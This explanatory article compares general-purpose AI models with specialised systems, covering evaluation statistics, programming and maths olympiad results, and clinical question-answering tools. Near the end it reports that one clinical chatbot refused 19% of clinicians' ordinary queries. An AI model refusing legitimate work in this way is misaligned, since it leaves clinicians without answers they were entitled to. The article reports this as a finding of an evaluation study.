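# General-purpose AI compared with specialised methods on practical tasks

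## What counts as general-purpose and what counts as specialised

A general-purpose model is a single AI model that people use for many unrelated tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. It can then translate a letter, write a program or answer a question about a drug. A specialised method is a model, algorithm or product built or tuned for one task or domain, such as a chess engine or a formula for the risk that a patient returns to hospital. Both now exist for many practical jobs. For example, a bank that wants to spot bad loans can describe each applicant to a chatbot or fit a small statistical model to its own records.

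*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) places that small statistical model at the narrow end of the range. Its examples are gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) and logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability). Such models are often very accurate on their own task but useless on any other, so a credit-risk model, for example, cannot summarise an earnings call.

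Breadth is a matter of degree and is separate from skill. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) draws on a scheme by Morris and colleagues that grades systems on both. In this scheme, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is very strong and very narrow, while the language models of 2024 are broad but near the bottom of the performance scale.

### Where the generality sits

People who argue about "general" AI often mean different things by it. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) describe how engineers came to reuse more of a system across tasks. In the 1990s engineers began to use one learning algorithm for many applications, though experts still had to design the inputs by hand for images and language. From about 2010 deep learning let engineers reuse the network architecture too, because the network found useful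 features in raw data. After 2018 they began to reuse the trained model itself. Bommasani and colleagues named a model of this kind, trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, a foundation model.

Most people now call AI general-purpose when the trained model itself can do many different tasks. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did a passable job on many tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do, given only a plain-language description of each task. This is called zero-shot use.

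A learning method can also be general even when each model it produces is specialised. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same self-play procedure to reach top strength at chess, shogi and Go, but each trained network plays only one game. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) therefore counts it as narrow, and *Chess AI* (2021) leaves open how well it would do if it had to learn several games at once. Similarly, the boosted-tree algorithm works on almost any table, but each model it produces works on only one. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) base their argument on this difference between doing tasks out of the box and learning to do them. They want the field to aim for fast learning of new skills instead of breadth, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that no single learning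 algorithm is best for every problem.

Domain foundation models fall between chatbots and single-purpose models. Their builders train them broadly on one kind of data, and users apply them to many tasks involving that data, but not to tasks outside it. TabPFN is one such model for data tables, and there are others for the atmosphere. These models are hard to classify. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as "narrow" in its version of the Morris table. But biologists have also used protein-structure models for other tasks, such as predicting which proteins interact, so these models could equally be called general. Giving domain foundation models their own class avoids having to choose between the two labels.

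Finally, the general-purpose part can be an agent that builds a new model for each task. An agent here is a language model that runs commands and writes and tests code on its own. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, tested this approach on machine maintenance. Their agents received data from some bearings, batteries or engines and had two hours to write a program that could predict, for instance, the remaining life of units the agents had never seen. Each program is highly specialised, and only the agent that wrote it is general. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) reports that such agents did not yet generalise to complex business workflows, though it also cites the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods tend to win eventually. If an agent writes a boosted-tree model that outperforms a hospital's own model, a general-purpose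 system has succeeded by using a specialised method, and it would be odd to credit only one of them.

The dispute is nearly as old as AI. In *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, Newell and Simon (1958) presented the General Problem Solver, a program meant for any problem that a user could state formally. It chose steps that narrowed the gap between the present state and the goal. It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but real problems had too many possible steps for it to handle. The rival approach was the expert system, a program built on experts' knowledge of one field. DENDRAL, which a Stanford group began in the mid-1960s, worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments an electron beam breaks it into. In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1971) estimated that rules for one chemical family, the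 amines, ran up to 30,000 times faster than the program's most general methods. For one amine with 14,715,813 possible structures, those rules and a second kind of measurement left a single candidate. The group kept the general routine for molecules that no specialised rules covered, and also wrote a program that derived new specialised rules from general theory, which is similar to what the agents of 2026 do. In *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) attributed the program's success to specific knowledge, contrary to the earlier view that intelligence is mostly reasoning power. They added that one success against a background of failed general systems did not settle which approach is better.

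### Ways of specialising

Many products that companies sell as specialised AI contain a general-purpose model, which the builders modify to varying degrees. *Context Matters* (2026), an essay on software that assigns a company's invoices to the right accounts, provides a running example.

Retrieval is the shallowest way to specialise a general-purpose model. The software searches a store of domain documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt, the text that the model receives. For a new invoice, these would be a handful of similar old invoices with the account codes that clerks gave them. The model's weights, or parameters, don't change, but retrieval can still improve results. *Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (2025) cites a method that added 4.7 points to a question-answering score without further training.

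A scaffold is a hand-written procedure that controls how a model samples, checks, selects or retrieves. The invoice software might look up the vendor in a database, apply the customer's tax rules and use a calculator to confirm that the charges add up to the total. The general-purpose model is again unchanged, but the scaffold can contain a great deal of human knowledge about the task, so a system built on the same model can still be specialised.

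Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further on examples from the task, such as a large archive of coded invoices. The result is still based on a general-purpose model, but too much fine-tuning causes "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of abilities the model had before. A related technique, distillation, trains a smaller model to copy a large model's answers on one task. Its main purpose is to save money and time, and the smaller model need not be general-purpose.

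Pretraining on domain data takes two forms. In continued pretraining, used for BioBERT in biomedicine, developers train an existing model on more raw text from the field, so a general-purpose model remains underneath. In training from scratch, used for PubMedBERT, there is no general-purpose model underneath. Training from scratch is expensive and, according to *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), requires more than 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of domain text, which many fields cannot supply. However, *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) points out that only a model trained from scratch can have a new vocabulary, in which a technical term is one unit instead of several fragments. The benefit of extra text probably also varies by field, since *ADEPT* (2025) notes that mathematics mostly requires reasoning and calculation, while medicine relies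 more on understanding and remembering concepts.

The deepest way to specialise is to give the model a purpose-built architecture, designed around the problem. One example is a network whose parts correspond to points on a grid over the globe. This kind of model is not built on a general-purpose one, although it may still use a general learning method.

If a plain chatbot beats a medical product that consists of another chatbot plus retrieval, then one general-purpose model has beaten another that had access to documents. The comparison did not include a purpose-built medical model.

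### Accuracy, AUROC and Elo

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. A test includes only a sample of the possible questions, so the figure needs a margin of error. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 72% to 88%. If researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed this way would contain the true rate. With 1,000 questions and the same 80% accuracy, the interval is roughly 77.5% to 82.5%.

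If one system gets 80 of 100 questions right and a rival gets 84, the rival has not clearly won. When both took the same test, the questions that only one of them got right are more informative than the two totals. If the rival alone was right on 14 questions and the first system alone on 10, the difference could easily be due to chance, because a fair coin tossed 24 times gives a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

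When no simple formula gives a confidence interval, researchers often use a bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, and recompute the score. They do this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Chen and colleagues did this with their 24 datasets. Their best agent removed on average 43.0% of a simple baseline's error, with an interval from 32.4% to 53.8%. The interval is wide because there are few datasets and the scores vary a lot between them.

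Accuracy is misleading when the event is rare. If 2% of patients die, a rule that predicts survival for everybody is 98% accurate but identifies none of the patients who die. Medical studies therefore often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly picked true case gets a higher risk score than a randomly picked false one, with ties counting half. For example, if two patients who died had predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who lived had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of a patient who died and one who lived. The model ranks every pair correctly except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

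AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every predicted risk in the example changes the probabilities considerably but leaves the AUROC at 0.83. A model with a good AUROC can also be a nuisance on a ward because of its false alarms. For example, a model that catches 90% of true cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of other patients looks good on the ROC curve, but among 1,000 patients, 10 of whom are true cases, it produces 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

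Elo ratings, which come from chess, rate players on a single scale based on their wins and losses. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected win rate of 1/(1+10^(-d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. This is 50% for equal ratings, 64% for a 100-point lead, 76% for 200 points and 91% for 400. After each game, the ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. If the largest possible change is 20 points, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 5 for winning and loses about 15 for losing. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players linked by a chain of games, so a rating of 2,000 on one site may not indicate the same strength as 2,000 on another.

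### What a fair comparison holds equal

A good measure does not help if the systems being compared took different tests. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) covers AI systems that probe computer networks for weaknesses. It reports that general-purpose systems succeeded 15–24% of the time on a shared benchmark (a standard test) and 74–92% of the time on benchmarks that researchers built for the purpose. Specialised systems scored 60–96% on benchmarks of their own. They seem far ahead of the lower range and about level with the higher one, but neither comparison is sound.

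Even with the same data, scoring conventions can differ. Researchers who predict the remaining life of aircraft engines usually cap it. With a cap of 125 cycles, an engine that has 200 left counts as having 125. If a model predicts 140 for that engine, its error is 60 cycles without the cap and zero if the cap applies to both numbers. Chen and colleagues found that capping alone can halve the reported error.

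The number of attempts matters as much. A system that solves a problem one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.8^10). If a checker can recognise the right answer, those tries are a legitimate use of test-time compute, the computation spent while answering. They still use ten times as much compute as a single try, so a rival with one try should get the same budget, or the difference should at least be noted. Access to tools should also be matched or reported. Chen and colleagues gave every agent a command line, a Python environment and internet access, barred them from fetching answers, and ran the finished programs offline on hidden machines.

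Release dates also affect comparisons between specialised and general models. *ELBench* (2026) tested two education models built by further training a large general model. Within months of their release, general models had matched or passed their education scores through ordinary version updates. Comparing a specialised model with a general one released a year later mostly measures a year of progress. Model size raises a similar problem. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports average scores of 25.0% for four science-specialised models and 37.3% for 24 general-purpose ones, but cautions that this does not separate the effect of specialisation from those of scale, training or settings. Isolating the effect of science training would require testing the same base model with and without it.

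Whether a specialised or a general-purpose model does better can also depend on which tasks are chosen for the comparison. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) compared Jev, a model specialised in choosing from a fixed list of answers, with 19 language models. Jev had the highest accuracy on two tests of knowledge and common sense, but it came last on a mathematics test, 17.7 percentage points below the median of the leading models.

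Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, is harder to see. Developers train language models on much of the public web, which includes old exam papers and their solutions. Suppose a model can solve 60% of unseen questions, but 20 of the 100 questions in a test were in its training data with their answers. If it recalls those 20 and solves 60% of the other 80, it scores 68%. General-purpose models are more exposed to contamination because so few people know what data they were trained on, but it can affect specialised methods too. Chen and colleagues note that in a well-known set of bearing recordings, segments of the same recording ended up in both the training and the test data, which inflated accuracy.

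They also checked whether their own agents remembered the datasets. The strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, identified 22 of the 24 datasets from task documentation that left out their names. But its lead over automated model-building software was about the same on little-known datasets (24 points) as on famous ones (23 points). This suggests that memory did not produce the lead, although the figure for little-known datasets comes from only five of them. An agent can also recognise a dataset without knowing its answers. Similarly, if general models do well on school subjects because the teaching material is public, as *ELBench* proposes, they have learned the subject in the ordinary way rather than memorised an answer key. The surest way to rule out memorised answers is to use a test that did not exist when the model's training ended, such as forecasting next week's weather or a programming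 contest with new problems.

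## Contest programming and mathematics

Another advantage of programming contests is that a computer grades the answers. The best-documented comparison of a specialised system with a general-purpose one uses the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for secondary-school students. Contestants get six problems over two five-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks. An easy subtask might limit the input to 1,000 numbers, so that a slow program passes, while the hardest allows a million and requires a faster algorithm. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their score on each subtask is the best score any of them achieves on hidden tests.

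### o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a specialised version of its general-purpose model o1. o1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI taught it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI turned o1 into a contest system.

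The engineers first continued o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with an emphasis on C++ and the contest's submission format.

They then built a scaffold around it. They wrote a separate version of each problem for every subtask, leaving out the details of the other subtasks, and had the model write 10,000 programs for each version. Since the rules allow only 50 submissions per problem, the rest of the scaffold chose among these candidates. The model wrote small programs to generate random test inputs, and others to check whether an input met the subtask's rules. An input counted as valid if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it. The scaffold ran every candidate on 256 valid inputs and grouped candidates that gave the same output on all of them. Programs in the same group probably use equivalent algorithms, so submitting several of them would waste attempts.

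The scaffold then ranked the groups. A learned function scored each program, with deductions for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the examples in the problem statement. A group's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for every submission already made from that group. The engineers tuned these penalties by simulating earlier olympiads. Finally, the scaffold submitted the top program from the top group, taking the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest. Once it had solved an easy subtask, it could discard any candidate for a harder one whose output differed from the accepted program's on the easy subtask's inputs.

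o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 programs at random would have given 156 points on average, so the selection procedure was worth 57 points. OpenAI also checked what would have happened with 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection at all. The score was then 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the scaffold could not pick them out.

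OpenAI later ran o3, its next general-purpose reasoning model, on the same six problems. This time the scaffold used no separate prompts for subtasks, no grouping and no generated tests. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, which was above the gold threshold, within the normal limit of 50 submissions.

Ratings on CodeForces, a programming contest website, show what each part of the specialisation contributed. OpenAI simulated contests from December 2023 and 2024, all held after the models' training data ended.

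| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra coding training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public examples | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, no hand-built procedure | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points. More than half of that gain, 285 points, came from rejecting programs that failed the examples in the problem statement. o3 rated 510 points higher than the full o1-ioi system, which under the Elo formula gives it an expected win rate of about 95% against that system.

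This is partly because o3 had learned to check its own work. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a simple but slow second program that tried every possibility. It then looked for mistakes by comparing the two programs' outputs on small inputs, where even the slow one finishes quickly. This method does much the same job as the generated tests in the o1-ioi scaffold, but o3 learned it in training, without anyone designing it for the contest.

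OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace hand-written contest strategies. That probably describes what happened, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation, because OpenAI also trained o3 with far more computation than o1. The o3 version in the IOI test was also newer than the one in the CodeForces test and was trained on more recent data, although that data ended before the contest and a search found none of the problems in it. The comparison also lacks a test of o3 inside the o1-ioi scaffold, which added 407 points to the rating of the model it was built for and might have helped o3 too. o1 might also have done as well as o3 if OpenAI had used all of the additional computation on programming problems.

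o3's score of 395.64 also depended on a scaffold. The model had 1,024 tries at each problem and 50 graded submissions, and a very simple rule chose which tries to submit.

### Later programming contests

For the 2025 IOI, OpenAI entered an ensemble of general-purpose reasoning models, none of them trained for the contest, and used another model and a basic rule to choose the submissions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. The ensemble finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. Its strongest model had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it without modification. This is better evidence of generality than the o3 result, because one set of weights did well in two quite different contests.

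General-purpose models did even better that September at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). University teams there have five hours for 12 problems and get no credit for partial solutions. Willison (2025) collected the companies' accounts. OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. GPT-5 solved 11, and an unreleased reasoning model solved the last on the ninth submission. An advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten. OpenAI's models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access.

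In 2026 an OpenAI system won an exhibition match against the finalists of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an OpenAI-sponsored event for the world's best competitive programmers. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. One of the problems took the system about three hours. A member of OpenAI's team said the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small scaffold for using more computation.

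Some systems were still specialised for competitions. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the chip company NVIDIA for IOI 2026. The team fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general-purpose model with 550 billion parameters, on worked solutions written by GLM-5.2, a stronger general-purpose model. Their scaffold, GenCorrect, works in five rounds. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the scaffold submits ten, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. The next round's prompt includes the scores on each subtask and three of the earlier programs, so the model can repair what failed.

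For the live contest, they increased the last round to 1,000 programs and ranked these on generated test inputs, much as o1-ioi had done. They also stored the model's weights at lower numerical precision. This lowered single-try accuracy by 6.6 percentage points but made the system 3.7 times as fast, which was worthwhile when the plan was to write thousands of programs within the time limit.

The system scored 535.4 points, above the best human contestant's 498.27 and the gold threshold of 361.12. Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously outscored the top human on an IOI problem set. They kept to the contest's limits on time, internet access and submissions, but the organisers did not supervise the run, which used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors.

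Fine-tuning accounted for only a small part of the improvement on the 2025 problems. Nemotron 3 Ultra averaged 273 points with a single program per problem. Fine-tuning on solutions from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised the average to 304, and GenCorrect, which added more attempts and feedback on them, raised it to 502. The special preparations for 2026 may not have mattered much either. When the researchers reran the contest five times with their standard procedure, scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score fell within that range.

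Their single-sample results are also awkward for the case for fine-tuning. On the 2025 problems, three general-purpose models that NVIDIA had not tuned did better than both of its tuned models:

| Model | IOI 2025, one sample per problem |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3% |
| NVIDIA's large model, tuned | 50.7% |
| NVIDIA's small model, tuned | 48.5% |
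| NVIDIA's large model, untuned | 45.5% |
| NVIDIA's small model, untuned | 21.7% |

The same three were ahead on the ICPC 2025 problems. The third test was LiveCodeBench Pro, where GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were still ahead but DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell behind both tuned models. Using GLM-5.2 as the teacher, as in the live contest, raised the large model to 59.4% on the IOI problems, still below GLM-5.2 itself. Fine-tuning here mainly transferred skill from a stronger general-purpose model to a weaker one. Running GLM-5.2 through GenCorrect too would help show whether specialisation adds anything beyond that.

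Fine-tuning looks much more useful for the small model than for the large one. The small model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, against 55 billion for the large one, yet after tuning it beat the untuned large model. For someone who has to pay for the computation, that saving could matter more than the top score.

By October 2026 the strongest general-purpose models no longer needed a contest scaffold. *IOI* (2026), a benchmark from the model-testing company Vals AI, covers 18 problems from three olympiads, including the 2026 one. Each model works in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, where it can write and run its own tests but has no internet access and gets no scores back. Only its final program counts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 100%. By comparison, NVIDIA's 535.4 points were 89% of the maximum, with 50 graded submissions per problem.

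The comparison is imperfect because NVIDIA competed live and started from a weaker model. But Vals AI states that the 2026 problems came out after the tested models had finished training, so memorised solutions should not explain the perfect scores on that year's set. Most models still score well below that, including GLM 5.3 at 68.44%.

### How AI systems search for proofs

Specialised systems for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) started out further from ordinary language models than those for contest programming. Contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours to write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. The hidden tests used to grade programs cannot grade a written proof, where one false step may ruin several pages of sound argument. Google DeepMind therefore used Lean, a formal language in which a proof is written as code and a small program called the kernel checks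 every step.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which treats proving a theorem in Lean as a single-player game. A position is the list of facts known so far and goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic, a short command that changes this list. Suppose the goal is to show that there is a prime larger than n. A good first move is to define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers up to n. Dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so p must be larger than n. The remaining moves must prove each part of that argument in Lean.

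A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests proof steps, called tactics, and estimates how far the proof is from completion. A tree search then explores the most promising lines, as AlphaZero does in chess. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score better. If a goal splits into two parts that need three and seven more tactics, the value is −7 instead of −10, because only the longest branch counts.

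AlphaProof learned by attempting problems and keeping the proofs that Lean accepted. People had written far too few problems in Lean, so a fine-tuned version of Gemini translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal ones. Mistranslations were tolerable because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continued to train during the test, on simplified or generalised variants of each problem. This raised the share of problems solved by 15 percentage points on two test sets, compared with a long tree search alone, but it could take hundreds of chip-days per problem.

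Geometry needed a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2. It combines a symbolic engine, which derives facts about a diagram by fixed rules, with a language model that suggests extra points and lines when those facts aren't enough. On the geometry problem of IMO 2024, the language model suggested a point E that makes angle AEB a right angle. This created several pairs of similar triangles, which led to the proof. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that the system solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems of the past 25 years.

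Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points at IMO 2024, one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The conditions were generous, with experts translating the problems into formal language by hand and the systems taking up to three days on some of them.

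A reasoning model searches differently, by writing an argument in ordinary language and switching approach when one is failing. Nothing outside the model checks the steps as it works, so it has to judge whether a proof is sound. In 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think used this method at the IMO and solved five problems for 35 points, enough for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model worked directly from the official problem texts and finished within the 4.5-hour limit. It explored several solutions in parallel and combined them before answering. The olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs. An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems.

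Some people object that this Gemini was less general than it sounds. Luong and Lockhart report that Google DeepMind gave it extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and problem-solving data, access to a curated collection of good solutions, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. This is fine-tuning plus some help in the prompt. Luong and Lockhart give no score for the same model without this help, and the IMO's confirmation covered the answers but not the system that produced them.

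I think the objection is fair but limited, and it would be odd to put this Gemini in the same class as AlphaProof. 

It needed neither hand translation nor a search engine built for mathematics, and human contestants study old solutions too. OpenAI's model is a useful second case because it later placed sixth at the IOI with the same weights. The evidence on how much the extra help mattered is mixed. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the public Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model available before the contest, fully solved only one problem in an outside test, even when it could choose among 32 attempts. But it also mentions a professor's claim to have reached gold level with that model by adding only a scaffold.

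A stronger objection, from Epoch AI, is that the 2025 contest could not show whether reasoning models had caught up with AlphaProof. On a difficulty scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, the five solved problems were rated 25 or lower and the unsolved one 50. AlphaProof's hardest success in 2024 was rated 40, and the 2025 contest had no problems between 25 and 50.

A specialised system did just as well that year. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, solved the same five problems and gave its proofs in Lean, so nobody had to check them by hand (*Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, 2025). The paper describes a system with three parts. One searches over Lean proof steps, another drafts a proof in ordinary language and breaks it into lemmas (intermediate results) to formalise, and a third solves geometry problems in the style of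 AlphaGeometry.

In July 2026, general-purpose models reached full marks on the maths Olympiad. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported 42 of 42 points for dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote. Two days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported the same score. Claude had no tools or scaffold, and its training data ended in May, before the contest. It wrote four solutions to each problem, and a panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each seven points. One solution needed another attempt with less reasoning because the first had reached the output limit.

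Anthropic arranged this grading itself, and two of the three AI judges were its own models, so the human grades are stronger evidence. The gold threshold was 29 points, the same as in 2024, compared with 35 in 2025. Since a similar share of contestants wins gold each year, the 2026 problems were probably about as hard overall as the 2024 problems, on which AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28. Easy problems are therefore unlikely to explain the perfect scores.

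### Lean as a tool for general-purpose models

Lean remains useful because a general-purpose model can write Lean code like any other code. The model drafts a proof, Lean reports the errors, and the model revises the proof until none remain. This process does not need a network trained to choose single tactics.

*Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that works this way. The service used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with no task-specific training, to prove 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American university competition. Running the model took 86% of the time, and checking proofs in Lean took 9%.

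The simple loop also works on open research problems. AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's newer agent for Lean, resolved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Eureka* reports that a basic loop between a model and Lean also solved all nine, although it cost more on the hardest.

*OEIS Open* (2026) found a larger difference on 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, while AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9% at a similar cost. The AlphaProof Nexus figure comes from an earlier run by Google DeepMind, so newer underlying models may account for some of the gap. Specialised provers have also improved. On the 2025 Putnam competition, AxiomProver solved all 12 problems and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

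A formalisation from 2026 shows how Lean complements a model that reasons in prose. In 1980 Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational if the whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on grow fast enough. Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, solved the main case in ordinary language. Such a proof can contain a gap that readers miss, so *LeanMarathon* (2026) used a scaffold for long formalisation projects to translate this result, and those of a second paper on Erdős problems, into Lean. It completed all seven target theorems in about 27,000 lines of code with no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

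Two papers are a small sample, and LeanMarathon required substantial hand-built engineering. But a general-purpose agent can also do this kind of work. The mathematician Boris Alexeev had already formalised one of the theorems with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In each case Lean's kernel checks the proof, and a better language model does not make that check redundant, because the result does not depend on trusting the model. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

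## Answering doctors' clinical questions

Most of the questions doctors ask at work can't be checked the way hidden tests check a program or Lean checks a proof. A good answer about treating a pelvic infection, for example, has to be correct, complete, safe and quick to read, and doctors often disagree about which of two answers is better. In June 2026, two research groups compared general-purpose models with specialised clinical tools and reached opposite conclusions.

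### OpenEvidence and UpToDate

OpenEvidence answers medical questions with references to the literature. It is free for verified US clinicians and earns money from advertising. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a *JAMA* study, reports that more than 950,000 US clinicians asked it 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. A third were about treatment and 14% about diagnosis. UpToDate Expert AI is the chatbot version of a long-established medical reference work. Its publisher, Wolters Kluwer, states on its product page, *UpToDate Expert AI*, that the chatbot draws only on the company's own content.

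Both tools are themselves built on language models. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model* lists several large language models and more than 30 AI agents among its system's parts. Neither company has published its full design, so it is unclear how much either product relies on further medical training, as Google's earlier Med-PaLM 2 did, and how much on retrieval.

Retrieval helps most when the answer is a detail that a model is unlikely to remember. For example, one doctor asked OpenEvidence what percentage of patients in the OPRA trial had N2 rectal cancer, which has spread to several nearby lymph nodes. A model with the trial report in its prompt can look up the figure, and the doctor can check it against the reference. Retrieval can also supply a guideline that changed after the model's training ended.

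Retrieving references can also make an answer worse. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, warned that these tools can fetch the wrong references. A model given an outdated guideline may repeat the outdated advice, and the citation then makes the mistake look reliable. Even with the right document, the model can misread it or apply it to a patient it doesn't fit. A tool restricted to a limited library may also find nothing relevant and refuse to answer.

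The general-purpose models could search the web in both 2026 studies. The studies therefore compared searching selected medical sources with searching the open web, rather than comparing retrieval with answering from memory.

### Two opposite results

The preprint *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) first compared the two tools with general-purpose models. The revised study, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 with Oermann as senior author, used newer models and had three stages.

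The first stage used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The best general-purpose model answered 97.4% correctly, and OpenEvidence answered 89.6% correctly. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 96–99% and 87–92%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The second stage used 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Each prompt comes with criteria written with physicians' help, such as whether the answer tells the user to seek urgent care. Three AI models judged by majority vote whether an answer met them. The gap was wider here, at 88.0 against 62.6.

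For the third stage, the researchers took 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's internal version of GPT. Twelve clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians rated each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.62, GPT-5.2 3.54 and Claude Opus 4.6 3.52. OpenEvidence averaged 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17, both slightly below the free AI summary that Google shows above its search results (3.27). All 12 clinicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools, although their scores for the same answer often differed by a point.

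UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, while the three general-purpose models and OpenEvidence refused 1–3%. These refusals may explain much of UpToDate's low average score. If raters had given every refusal the minimum score of 1, UpToDate's other answers would have averaged about 3.7, similar to the general-purpose models.

The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or hallucinations (invented facts). This is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because 100 queries are too few to distinguish a system that makes one dangerous error from one that makes three.

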